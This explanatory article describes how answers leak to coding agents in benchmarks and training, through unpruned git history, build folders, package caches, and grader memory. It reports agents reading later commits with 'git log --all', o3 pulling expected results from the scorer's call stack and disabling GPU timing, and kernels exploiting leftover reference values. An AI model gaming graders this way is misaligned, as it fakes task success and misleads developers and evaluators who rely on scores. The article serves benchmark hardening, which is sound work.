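# Ground-truth leakage to coding agents through repositories, memory and the filesystem

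## What does it mean for answers to leak when the grader is out of reach?

A coding agent is an AI system that does software work by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers mostly judge this work with an automated grader, usually a suite of tests, which runs on the finished code and returns a pass or a fail. Whoever builds the grader has to give it the right answer in some form, and this ground truth has to be stored somewhere. An answer leak is a route by which the agent can read the ground truth while it works, even though it cannot change the grader. In a typical case, the task is to fix a bug, and the project's files on the agent's machine still include the later change that fixed it. If the agent finds that change, it can pass the tests by copying it.

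### How a coding agent works

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides a coding agent into two parts, a large language model and a harness. The model can only take in text and return text. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that carries out its commands. The harness starts each run with a history that contains only the task, and sends it to the model with a list of tools, typically a command shell and a file editor. When the model replies with a command, the harness runs it, adds the reply and the output to the history, and sends the updated history back. The run ends when the model replies without a command. The trajectory is the resulting record of the model's reasoning, its commands and their outputs.

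Any score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states. The harness can make a large difference. With a custom harness, Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

The agent loop can leak answers because whatever a command prints becomes part of what the model reads next. Even if the opening prompt contains only a bug report, anything that a command on that machine can display may end up in the model's input.

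### The parts of a repository task

Most of the evidence on answer leaks comes from tasks that researchers build out of real software projects. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped every candidate where no test went from failing to passing or where the installation broke. That left 2,294 tasks. Each task has five parts, and the agent should receive only two of them, the issue text and the old code.

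| Part | What it is | Typical size in SWE-bench | Does the agent get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | The bug report or feature request, as a user wrote it | 195 words | Yes |
| Repository at the base commit | The project as it stood before the fix | 3,010 files, 438,000 lines, without tests | Yes |
| Gold patch | The maintainers' own fix | 32.8 lines in 1.7 files | No |
| Fail-to-pass tests | Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it | 9.1 tests | No |
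| Pass-to-pass tests | Tests that pass before and after, and guard against new damage | 51 tests (median) | Not as a list, though many already sit in the repository |

To grade an attempt, the evaluator applies the agent's change to the base commit and runs the tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which uses the same format, describes comparing the results with a list of expected transitions, in which the failing tests now pass and the passing tests still pass. The evaluator uses the tests as a proxy for a correct fix. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists later benchmarks that extend the format beyond Python bugs to Java and other languages, issues that include images, and building new features.

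In 2023 the withheld parts needed little guarding, because the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested could not run commands. A search program picked files from the repository and pasted them into the prompt with the issue, and the model answered with a patch. Claude 2, the best of them, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A later commit in the repository's history could not have helped it because the procedure would not have put that commit into the prompt, whereas an agent with a shell can run a command to read it.

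The grader's verdicts are used both to measure models and to train them. The share of tasks an agent passes is its benchmark score, which researchers use to track progress and companies consult when they choose a model. The verdict on a single task can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a developer lets a model attempt a task many times and adjusts it so that whatever it did in the rewarded attempts becomes more likely. Gui explains that tests are appealing as a reward because no human has to judge the result, so the method scales. But this also means that no human notices when a pass came from a copied answer, and training reinforces the copying just as it would an honest repair.

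Reward hacking is the general term for earning a high score or reward without doing the task as intended. The term fits benchmarks a little loosely, because a model under evaluation receives no reward. METR, a research organisation that tests new models, still uses it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) and treats cheating on its evaluations as evidence of what the models learned to do in training.

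### Changing the grader and reading its answers

In computer security, a system has integrity if outsiders cannot alter it, and confidentiality if they cannot read its secrets. A grader needs both, so the agent must not be able to change the tests, the scoring code or the report of the results, and it must not be able to read the ground truth.

An invented task shows how integrity can hold while confidentiality fails. A user of a calendar library reports that its function for counting the days between two dates is one day short whenever the period includes 29 February. The maintainers fix the function and add a test that checks that the count from 28 February 2024 to 1 March 2024 is 2. An evaluator turns this into a task. The agent works in a sealed container, and the grader runs on another machine with its own copy of the tests, taking only the edited source file from the container. If that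 file also has no way of interfering with the test program when it runs there, the grader's integrity is perfect.

However, the person who built the container forgot to delete a temporary folder containing a file with the two dates and the number 2. The agent reads the file and adds a line that returns 2 only for those dates. The test passes, although the function still miscounts all other leap years. The grader works as designed and correctly reports that the test passed.

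If the forgotten folder holds the gold patch instead, and the agent copies it, the function becomes correct for all dates. No test could distinguish the copied code from code the agent worked out itself, because the two may be identical. This matters little to a user who only wants the library fixed, but it makes the pass worthless as a measure of what the agent can do. The evidence of copying is in the trajectory, which includes the command that opened the folder.

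Integrity can also fail while the answers stay secret. In one of METR's examples, OpenAI's o3 replaced the evaluator for a programming-contest task with a stub that always reported success, which required no knowledge of the right answer.

Recent catalogues of benchmark flaws make the same distinction. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the flaws behind past incidents into eight classes. It lists "isolation failure", where agent and evaluator share an environment that the agent can modify, separately from "answers shipped with the test", where the agent can reach the reference solution. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) also separates the disclosure of evaluation information from tampering with the checks, but places both under one security goal, the mutual isolation of agent and grader. That grouping makes sense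 for a shared environment, which exposes the tests to both reading and rewriting. But the calendar task used two machines and still leaked. Moving the grader elsewhere protects its verdict but does not remove an answer that somebody included with the task.

Evaluations may need to keep only a little information secret. Houlamy and colleagues assume the agent knows every line of the grading code and require secrecy only for the test data, such as expected answers and unreleased cases, and for the seed used to generate any random test inputs.

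### What leaks, and from where

Some forms of ground truth are more useful to an agent than others. The gold patch is a complete solution that the agent can simply copy. An agent with the hidden tests still has to write the solution, but it can see exactly what the grader checks, which can include details that no one could learn from the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from the Python tool pylint. The tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a good fix that uses any other name fails. An agent that had read the tests would know the name, so on a task like this, a leak can raise the score above what a competent and honest engineer would get.

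Expected outputs are narrower still. Houlamy and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. An agent that has seen `"ace"` in the tests can hard-code it and leave the feature unbuilt. Precomputed reference values work similarly, but the grader calculates them during the run by putting the same input through an implementation known to be correct.

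Answers can still leak from the agent's side. One source is the repository, whose history may include commits made after the base commit. According to Gui, task builders usually clone the whole project and reset it to the earlier state, and careless processing leaves the later commits in the repository. The repository may also hold git history left by earlier trials, which Anthropic saw Claude examine to gain an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations. Another source is the rest of the disk, where temporary folders, caches and installed packages may hold a stray test suite or a newer release of the same software.

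The last is the memory of a running program. METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, and the scoring code compared the routine's output with a known correct result. The model's routine searched through the program's chain of active function calls, found the result that the scorer had already computed, and returned it. This leak defeated the correctness check. The routine also tampered with the speed check by disabling the synchronisation that the timer depended on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. A single trajectory can therefore contain both a leak and a loss of integrity.

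An open network connection gives agents another route to the answers. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that some agents looked up newer versions of the code on GitHub or installed them with a package manager.

### Leaks during a run and answers learned in training

Hamin and Edelman call this kind of access "solution contamination". The term is unfortunate, because "contamination" in machine learning usually means that the test material was in the model's training data, so the model has the answer before the run begins. SWE-bench Verified, for example, lost its standing over contamination in this older sense.

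OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and the 500 tasks that passed became the standard measure for coding models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons.

One problem was bad tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description left out. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had put the share of invalid tasks at 5% to 10%.

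The other reason was that models had been trained on the solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much task-specific detail they revealed. All three could reproduce the gold patch, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions and could have leaked some of them in its prompts, so OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for this. It published examples but no overall rate, so the finding shows that models from three developers are contaminated, but not how extensively.

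The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires something that the description omits, a model that has seen the fix has an advantage over one that has not. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning, along with roughly which release had introduced it.

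OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. The main faults were again in the tests and the prompts. Answer leaks are a further problem, and would remain even if every test were sound and no model had ever seen the repository.

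OpenAI compares training on the solutions to giving students the exam questions and answers beforehand. A run-time leak is more like an answer key left in the exam room. Using it leaves evidence, because the agent must issue a command to read the answer and the harness records that command. Recalling a solution from training may leave no evidence unless the model mentions it, as GPT-5.2 did. Gui counts recall as honest work because the model had the knowledge before the run began. This is compatible with OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark, since Gui is judging what the agent did and OpenAI is judging what the score means.

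Recall and leaks also need different remedies. Jimenez and colleagues proposed adding tasks newer than the model to deal with recall from training data. They also compared results on tasks from before and after 2023, saw little difference for most models, and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by generating a newer version of the code. That conclusion was reasonable for systems that solved fewer than one task in twenty, but OpenAI's audit has superseded it. New tasks still help against recall but not against leaks, since a builder can leave future history in a repository from last month as easily as in one from 2019. Sealing the agent's environment helps against leaks but not against recall. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can hide solutions that are already public and that a model may remember.

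A model that remembers a fix exists can also go looking for it. Gui gave a model a bug in the video software FFmpeg, inside a container with no network access and no commits later than the version it was given. The model recalled that the project had committed a fix and tried to download the current source. When that failed, it searched the repository for later commits, found none, and worked out a fix from the code.

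## How does a repository's history give away the fix?

The FFmpeg repository in the last example held no later commits because Gui had removed them. Git, the version-control program these projects use, lets users recover work they deleted by mistake, so several commands that seem to erase history only hide it. A task builder who overlooks this can leave the fix in the repository the agent receives.

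### What git stores

Git stores a project as a set of objects and names each object by its hash, a string of letters and digits computed from the object's content. Gui describes four types of object. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the files and subfolders in a folder. A commit points to one tree, which captures the whole project at one moment. The commit also records an author, a message and the hashes of its parents, which are the commits directly before it. A tag object attaches a name and a message to a commit, usually to mark a release.

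Git stores each commit as a snapshot and shows what it changed by comparing that snapshot with the parent's. For the commit that fixed a bug, the differences include the gold patch and often the hidden tests, since the maintainers changed both in the same pull request. Running `git show <hash>` can therefore print everything the task builder meant to withhold, and `git cherry-pick <hash>` can copy the change into the agent's files.

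The agent first has to find that commit, and it cannot reach it by following links from the base commit. Those links lead only backward, toward the project's first commit, because each commit records its parents but not its children, which did not exist when git computed the commit's hash.

The agent can also start from references, which are names that point to commits. A branch moves forward with each new commit, while a tag normally stays where the maintainers put it. A remote-tracking branch, such as `origin/main`, records where a branch on the project's server was when git last fetched from it. Git also keeps a reflog, which lists the earlier positions of each reference, and `ORIG_HEAD`, which records the position before a reset.

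An object is reachable if a chain of links leads to it from some reference. Moving or deleting a reference can make an object unreachable, but the object stays on the disk until git's garbage collection deletes it. By default, garbage collection keeps any object younger than two weeks and treats everything in the reflog as reachable. Most objects are stored in packfiles, compressed files that each hold many objects. An ordinary text search of the disk would not find a line of the fix in a packfile, but git's own commands can read packfiles.

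### Cleaning up a five-commit history

Suppose the calendar library with the leap-year bug has five commits. C is the base commit, D contains the fix and its test, and E is the next release, which the maintainers tagged `v2.1`.

```
A --- B --- C --- D --- E
            |     |     |
          base   fix   tag v2.1
```

The builder clones the project after all five commits exist. In the new copy, the branch `main`, the remote-tracking branch `origin/main` and the tag `v2.1` all point to E. The builder then cleans the copy in six steps.

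| Step | What still leads to the fix in D | A command that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hard reset to C | `origin/main`, the tag, the reflog, `ORIG_HEAD` | `git log --all` |
| 2. Remove the remote | The tag, the reflog, `ORIG_HEAD` | `git log --all` |
| 3. Delete the tag | The reflog, `ORIG_HEAD` | `git reflog` |
| 4. Expire the reflog and delete `ORIG_HEAD` | No reference, but D and E are still on the disk | `git fsck --lost-found` |
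| 5. Prune at once (`git gc --prune=now`) | Nothing; A, B and C remain | None |
| 6. Start a fresh repository with one commit | Nothing; only the files as they stood at C remain | None |

The hard reset creates the task by moving `main` back to C and restoring the files as they stood then, which brings back the bug. Commits D and E are still reachable because `origin/main` and the tag point to E. A plain `git log` lists only C, B and A, so a builder who checks with that command will wrongly conclude that the fix has gone. `git log --all` starts from every reference and lists E and D as well. An agent can also list only the commits it should not see by asking for the range from its current position to `origin/main`.

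Removing the remote deletes the server's address and `origin/main`. The tag remains, because git keeps all tags in one list rather than sorting them by the server they came from. In a real project, a tag on a recent release gives access to every commit between the base commit and that release, which may be years of work.

Once the builder has deleted the tag, `git log --all` no longer shows D or E. But the reflog still records that `main` pointed to E before the reset, so anyone who runs `git reflog` can find E's hash and step back to D. Expiring the reflog and deleting `ORIG_HEAD` removes the last pointers, which makes both commits unreachable. `git fsck`, which checks a repository for damage, still reports E as a dangling commit because no other commit lists it as a parent, and E still records D as its own parent. The agent could also use `git cat-file` to list every object in the store,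 including unreachable ones.

Pruning is the first step that deletes the fix. The builder has to run `git gc --prune=now`, because a plain `git gc` spares unreachable objects for a two-week grace period, and everything in a new clone is still within it. `git prune` doesn't work either, because it deletes only unreachable objects stored as separate files, and a fresh clone's objects arrive in a packfile.

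The order of the steps also matters. If the builder prunes before deleting the tag or expiring the reflog, git still treats D as reachable and keeps it. Deleting the tag afterwards hides D from `git log --all` but leaves it on disk.

Even when a repository has been pruned correctly, an agent may be able to reach another copy. A repository can borrow objects from another one on the same machine through a file named `alternates`, and pruning the borrower does not remove D from the lender. An agent with a network connection can also download the history again. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) shows an agent on a Django task trying, and failing, to clone the last 1,000 commits of the public project into a temporary folder.

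For the sixth step, the builder deletes the `.git` folder, where git keeps all its data, and starts a new repository from the files as they were at C. Its single commit has no parents, so A and B disappear along with D and E. This is cruder than pruning but harder to get wrong, because the builder doesn't have to find every reference that might lead to the fix.

### How users found the leak in SWE-bench

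SWE-bench's build script reset each repository and removed the remote, but it left other references in place. The maintainers had believed these steps were enough to hide later commits, but a 2025 post on bayes.net warned that they were not. Whether any model would look for those commits or use them was still speculation at that point.

In September 2025, the AI researcher Jacob Kahn opened issue 465 in the benchmark's public repository, titled "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation". One of his examples was a run of Claude 4 Sonnet on the task pytest-6202, which concerns a bug in the Python testing tool pytest. The agent read commits from after the base commit. It then reasoned that the bug was already fixed in later versions of pytest, and that it should apply the same fix to the version it had been given, 5.2.4.

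By then SWE-bench was almost two years old. Members of its team said they had read many agent trajectories without seeing the problem, and that only the most recent models seemed to exploit it. One of them suggested that these models might have learned to do so in training.

The team estimated that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of the runs of a tiny fraction of agents, and that the overall trend in scores was unchanged. That may well have been right for the agents submitted up to then, but the evidence was thin, because the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old trajectories. The estimate was also a weak guide to future models, since the team said the behaviour was new and had appeared in the most recent ones.

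The maintainers repaired the benchmark in two pull requests, numbers 471 and 533, and released new containers in which an agent could no longer read the later commits. They also began building a website where anyone could browse and search the trajectories, which people previously had to download in bulk. Some evaluators remove later history themselves. The research group Epoch AI, for example, removes all history after the date of each task's original issue, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

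### The same fault in SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published SWE-Bench Pro in the same month as Kahn's report. Its repositories were cleaned even less thoroughly than SWE-bench's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup only did a hard reset to the base commit. This is the first row of the table, where even the remote-tracking branches still lead to the fix. A user reported the leak before the end of 2025 as issue 7 in the benchmark's public repository, and a second report followed as issue 93.

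The fault was still there in May 2026, when it turned up in a training run at Poolside, which develops coding models. Adams and his co-authors, who run evaluations there, became suspicious when a model's score jumped over a weekend during training with no matching gain on other benchmarks. They found that the task images contained unpruned history and that the agent was searching it for the reference solution.

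In one published run, this took the agent only three commands. The task concerned how Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, converts the types of configuration values. The agent wrote that it would search the git history for a possible reference implementation. It then ran `git log`, filtering for `ensure_type`, the relevant function. It used the `--all` option, without which the command would have searched only the base commit and its ancestors. The output included several recent commits. The agent picked the most promising one, listed the files it had changed, and printed the whole change to see "the expected implementation".

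Adams and colleagues then found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and partial fixes in two other related benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual removed the other branches but kept tags that could lead to the solution, as in the second row of the table. SWE-PolyBench's published images were safe, but the code for building them still had the fault, so newly built images would have the leak.

SWE-PolyBench helps explain why the fault kept returning after Kahn described it publicly. A benchmark circulates as build scripts, finished images, and adapters that let other people's harnesses run it, and each of these needs its own fix. Poolside's team submitted pull request 94 to SWE-Bench Pro, pull request 101 to Multi-SWE-bench, and two more to Harbor, a framework for running agents on many benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety patched its own adapter and warned that the official Harbor images of SWE-Bench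 Pro might still be vulnerable. Two laboratories can therefore report scores on nominally the same benchmark when only one of them has removed the answers.

Scale AI has since revised the benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they removed the git history from the task images, so the images no longer contain the commit with the fix. They also cut off the agent's network access.

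Some figures exist for how often agents tried to use the history. They come from Datacurve, a company that sells training data and maintains a rival coding benchmark called DeepSWE. Its engineers examined runs on SWE-Bench Pro as well as trials of their own. Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, a conference talk, gives the share of runs in which a model tried to recover the gold patch from the git history:

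| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% |
| Gemini models, on average | About 1% |
| GPT models | None observed |

These are rates of attempts, so they do not show how many attempts succeeded or how many passes depended on a copied fix. Shi did not give the number of runs behind each percentage or separate the SWE-Bench Pro runs from Datacurve's own trials. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in showing that an older benchmark leaks. Still, the gap between the Claude models and the others is large. If the percentages are even roughly right, the SWE-bench team's "tiny fraction" was a poor guide to what these two later models did.

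DeepSWE should be less exposed to this problem. Its tasks are newly written rather than taken from past pull requests, so the public project never contained the reference solution. In version 1.1, Datacurve nevertheless removed every Git reference and every commit except the base commit.

### A fix from before the base commit

The cleanups up to and including pruning are all meant to remove commits made after the base commit. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) shows, through one case, that the answer can also be in the project's earlier history.

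The bug was in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from HTML submitted by website users. A faulty comparison of HTML tag names had weakened this protection. According to the bug report, the problem was a regression, meaning that an earlier bug, issue 56, had come back. The researchers gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. They normally strip the history from their repositories, but they deliberately kept all of it for this test.

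Before editing any code, the agent noticed the hint about the regression and decided to look up how the developers had fixed the bug the first time. It ran a single `git log` query for issue 56 and opened the resulting commit, which made exactly the same code change as the maintainers' fix for the new bug. The agent's edits followed that commit almost line for line, and it said in its closing message that it had used the earlier fix as a pattern. The patch passed both the test for the vulnerability and the developers' test.

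The commit the agent found appears to be the original repair of issue 56, and therefore older than the base commit. If so, deleting tags and pruning would not have removed it, because it is an ancestor of the base commit and remains in any version of the history that keeps those ancestors. In the calendar example, this would be as if the maintainers had fixed the leap-day count in A and broken it again in B.

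Le and colleagues call the agent's query a reasonable way to understand a regression, and say that a human developer would have done the same. They blame any benchmark that ships a project's history together with the bug, rather than the agent. They recommend a shallow clone, which downloads only the most recent commits, or an archive of the files with no history. A shallow clone solves the problem only if the builder takes it at the base commit and limits it to that one commit. Their own default is the sixth step in the table, a new repository with a single commit.

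The bluemonday case is one run on one task, so we can't infer from it how often old commits contain the answer. It does show that pruning can leave the answer in the repository, because pruning keeps the history a developer would have had on the day of the bug report, including any earlier fix of the same bug. Reducing the repository to one commit removes that earlier fix, but it also removes material an engineer would normally consult.

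A one-commit repository can also cause problems, because some projects read their Git history when they build or run tests, for example to get a version number from the latest tag. Some evaluators therefore restore the history for grading. Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, replaces the `.git` folder with a one-commit repository before the agent starts and restores the original history only when it scores the result.

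The Center for AI Safety does much the same in its adapter for SWE-Bench Pro, but its build script puts the original `.git` folder in a hidden directory inside the container so that the test script can retrieve it later. The commit with the fix therefore stays on the agent's disk for the whole run. Unless file permissions block access, an agent that searched the disk widely enough could find it.

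## How do answers leak through files on disk and running programs?

Besides a hidden `.git` folder, a task builder can leave build folders, package caches and spare copies of the source code on the agent's disk. These may also contain the fix, and deleting the Git history does not remove them.

The agent usually works in a container started from an image, which is a saved copy of a whole filesystem, including the project, its programming language and the libraries it needs. Someone builds the image after the maintainers have published their fix, sometimes years later. By then, the servers that supply software for the build offer versions that include the fix.

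### Why an image keeps traces of the fix

Task builders also have to run the fix, because they check each task's tests with and without it, as the SWE-bench researchers did. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the same check in the team's pipeline. If the builder runs this check in a container and then saves that container as an image, the image may include extra files created by building and testing the project, along with the buggy code.

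In the calendar example, the builder might apply the leap-year fix, build the library, run the tests and then restore the old source file. The disk could end up like this:

```
/work/calendar/dates.py                 old code, with the bug
/work/calendar/build/lib/dates.py       fixed copy, made by the build
/work/calendar-2.1/dates.py             newer release, unpacked next door
/opt/conda/pkgs/calendar-2.1/           newer release, in a package cache
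/root/.cache/pip/.../calendar-2.1.whl   newer release, as an archive
/tmp/check/test_dates.py                hidden test
```

Building a Python project often copies its source files into a folder named `build/lib`. Restoring the original file does not change the copy. Git ignores build folders in most projects, so a hard reset leaves the copy in place, as does `git clean` unless it is run with the `-x` option. Replacing the whole history with a single commit can also leave the folder in place.

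The newer release can be installed without the builder requesting it. If a testing tool in the image depends on the calendar library, the installer may download the latest version, which includes the fix. A Python environment normally holds one version of each package, but an image can contain several environments. Package managers also keep copies of what they download or build, and these remain after a package is uninstalled. The installer pip caches wheels, the zip archives used to distribute Python packages, and the package manager Conda keeps a folder of unpacked packages.

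An agent can find most of these copies with ordinary tools. A text search of the disk for the name of the broken function lists every uncompressed file that contains it. Comparing the old `dates.py` with the one in `build/lib` then shows the maintainers' change. Since `build/lib` is inside the project folder, an agent searching only for where the project uses the function could find the fix by accident.

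Tasks that ask for a whole new feature can be even more exposed. A builder can create such a task by deleting an existing feature's code from a project. If the builder installed the project before deleting the code, every copy the installer made still contains the finished feature.

### Copied code in Maco-RL

Agents have used several of these routes in practice. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models by reinforcement learning on several kinds of task at once, including SWE-bench-style bug repair and feature development. The feature-development tasks used CodeWorld, an environment the team adapted from the FeatureBench benchmark. In CodeWorld, the agent receives a requirements document, has to change several files, and earns a reward of 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

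The team describes three cases of copying:

- On a Django task from SWE-bench, the model printed the fix with `git show`, changed the target function and checked the result.
- On a CodeWorld task, it copied an implementation from `build/lib` into the folder where it was supposed to write one.
- On a FeatureBench task, it recovered the missing code from a parallel source directory and then dealt with the import errors that followed.

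Models also recovered code from wheel archives and Conda caches. The Django case is another example of the history leak. The benchmark's maintainers had already released repaired containers, so the team was presumably using other images.

In one early training run, copying of this kind occurred in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward, so a trajectory with copying was about five times as likely to earn the reward as one without. A probable reason is that the tasks were hard. In the team's initial screening, a model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. The ratio does not measure how much copying helped on any given task, because some tasks may have had leaks and others not.

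Zhang and colleagues then removed the Git history that exposed fixes, the build artifacts, the installed copies of the target projects and the parallel source directories. They also isolated and restored the protected test files, which guards against an agent changing the tests but not against it copying answers.

Removing answers from a repository's history can leave them available elsewhere. The Qwen Team had removed later commits from its training repositories and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. Its agents still searched the history in 21.11% of runs, but these runs passed slightly less often than average (56.55% against 59.99%). In 4.32% of runs, the agent retrieved what the team calls a "solution artifact", and 72.34% of those runs passed. Solution artifacts may include material from outside the disk, and the runs that retrieved them may have involved easier tasks,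 but the results are consistent with the answers being gone from the history and still available elsewhere.

METR also reports that recent models cheated on its tasks by gaining access to an existing implementation or answer that the scorer used to check their work. On one task, built around programming-contest problems in Rust, the agent often assumed that it had been given the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the model might have picked up the habit in training, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether looking for answers that do not exist is cheating. These runs show that agents may look for leaked answers even without any sign that there are some.

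### Reading a value from the grader's memory

When a grader computes its expected results during the run, they exist only in the grading program's memory, not on disk.

An operating system normally keeps each program's memory separate. This protection does not help when the grader loads the agent's file and calls the agent's function directly, as Python test suites commonly do, because the grader and the agent's code then run in a single process and share the same memory.

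Suppose the task is to compute running totals, so that the input 3, 1, 4 gives 3, 4, 8. A simple grader might look like this:

```python
def grade(candidate, x):
    expected = reference(x)      # 3, 4, 8
    start = clock()
    actual = candidate(x)        # the agent's code runs here
    wait_for_gpu()
    elapsed = clock() - start
    return same(actual, expected), elapsed
```

Python keeps a record, known as the call stack, of all function calls that have started but not finished. Each entry, or frame, holds the variables of one call. While `candidate` runs, `grade` is still waiting for it to return, so the frame for `grade` is on the stack and contains `expected`. Python lets any function inspect the frame of the function that called it, and the frames before that, because debuggers need this access. The agent's function can therefore read 3, 4, 8 from the frame for `grade` and return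 them without adding anything up.

o3 got the scorer's result this way in the METR task mentioned earlier, which asked for a fast kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor, or GPU). The function, `prefix_sum` (another name for running totals), used a helper named `_find_ref_tensor` to search for the result. If the helper found it, the function did no work on the GPU.

o3's interference with the timing exploited the way programs use a GPU. A program hands a job to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the job to finish, so a timer has to call a synchronisation function that waits for the GPU. In the example above, `wait_for_gpu` does this. o3's code disabled the real synchronisation function as soon as the scorer imported the file, before any test began, so METR's timer stopped without waiting.

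o3 could have used either exploit without the other. If it had only read the reference result, the scorer would have received the right values from a function that computed nothing. The function might have looked nearly as fast even with an accurate timer, since there was no new GPU work to wait for. With only the synchronisation disabled, o3 would still have needed a kernel that produced correct totals, and the scorer would have recorded a false time for it.

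In this kind of leak, the code the agent submits reads the answer during grading. Unlike with a file on disk, the agent never has to see the answer and only has to know how the grader works. The comments o3 wrote show that it knew when the scorer would call the synchronisation function. Putting the grader on another machine does not prevent the leak if the grader loads the submitted file into the process that holds the expected results. The trajectory shows code that looks for an answer, but it may not contain the answer.

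Changing the order of the calls would help only partly. If `grade` called `candidate` before `reference`, there would be no `expected` on the stack to read. But the agent's function could still find `reference` through the same frame and call it.

Sharing a process also lets the agent's code change how the grader behaves. In another of METR's examples, o3 returned a special object instead of an array and redefined comparison so that the object always counted as equal to whatever the scorer compared it with. This meant o3 did not need to know the correct values.

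### Results left in GPU memory

A kernel can also return the right answer without searching for it. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks, asks models to replace operations in the machine-learning library PyTorch with faster GPU kernels. The grader runs the original PyTorch code as a reference and compares its output with the kernel's. *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by the benchmark's makers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists several common reward hacks, including kernels that compute nothing. These kernels passed because the grader read their output from the memory that held the reference's output.

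This can happen because PyTorch reuses GPU memory. When a program no longer needs an array, PyTorch keeps the array's memory block and can assign it to a new array without clearing it. In the running-totals example, the reference writes 3, 4, 8 into a block. If the grader saves a copy for the comparison and releases the block, the agent's kernel may get the same block for its output. A kernel that writes nothing would then return 3, 4, 8.

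*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write GPU kernels, reports the same fault in KernelBench's original grader. A kernel that correctly computed only part of the output would pass, because the rest of the memory block still held the reference's values. The fix was to run the model's kernel before the reference.

The partly finished kernels show that this leak can happen without any attempt to cheat. A model may fail to write half of the output because of an ordinary programming mistake, and the grader will still accept the kernel. Because a kernel that does less work tends to finish sooner, any search that keeps the fastest passing kernels will favour those that rely on leftover results.

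Sakana AI ran a search of this kind on KernelBench. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that their system found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. An outside user helped to identify the exploit. Lange and colleagues do not say what the memory contained, so it is unconfirmed whether leftover reference results were the cause.

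An implausible speed-up on KernelBench does not always mean that an answer leaked. A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), excluded tasks with flaws such as inefficient reference code or outputs that barely varied, and its average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. One excluded task applies softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, to a list with only one number. The result is always 1, so a kernel can write in that value and skip the calculations that lead up to it. A kernel that did this ran more than 120 times faster, but anyone who read the task closely could have worked out the answer.

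*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, reports how often agents used some related exploits. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. In 67 cases, the kernel saved its correct output during the correctness check and returned the saved copy during the timing runs. This also relies on memory, but it is not an answer leak, because the kernel first had to compute the result itself. Interference with the timer was more common. The agent's code replaced the timing functions in 134 cases, and in 100 it moved work to a GPU queue that the timer did not record.

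An impossibly short running time can show that a kernel has done no work. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in the number format used, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter time means that the kernel skipped some of the work or that the timer is wrong. This check would miss a kernel that leaves out a small part of the output but runs at a normal speed.

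### What each route exposes

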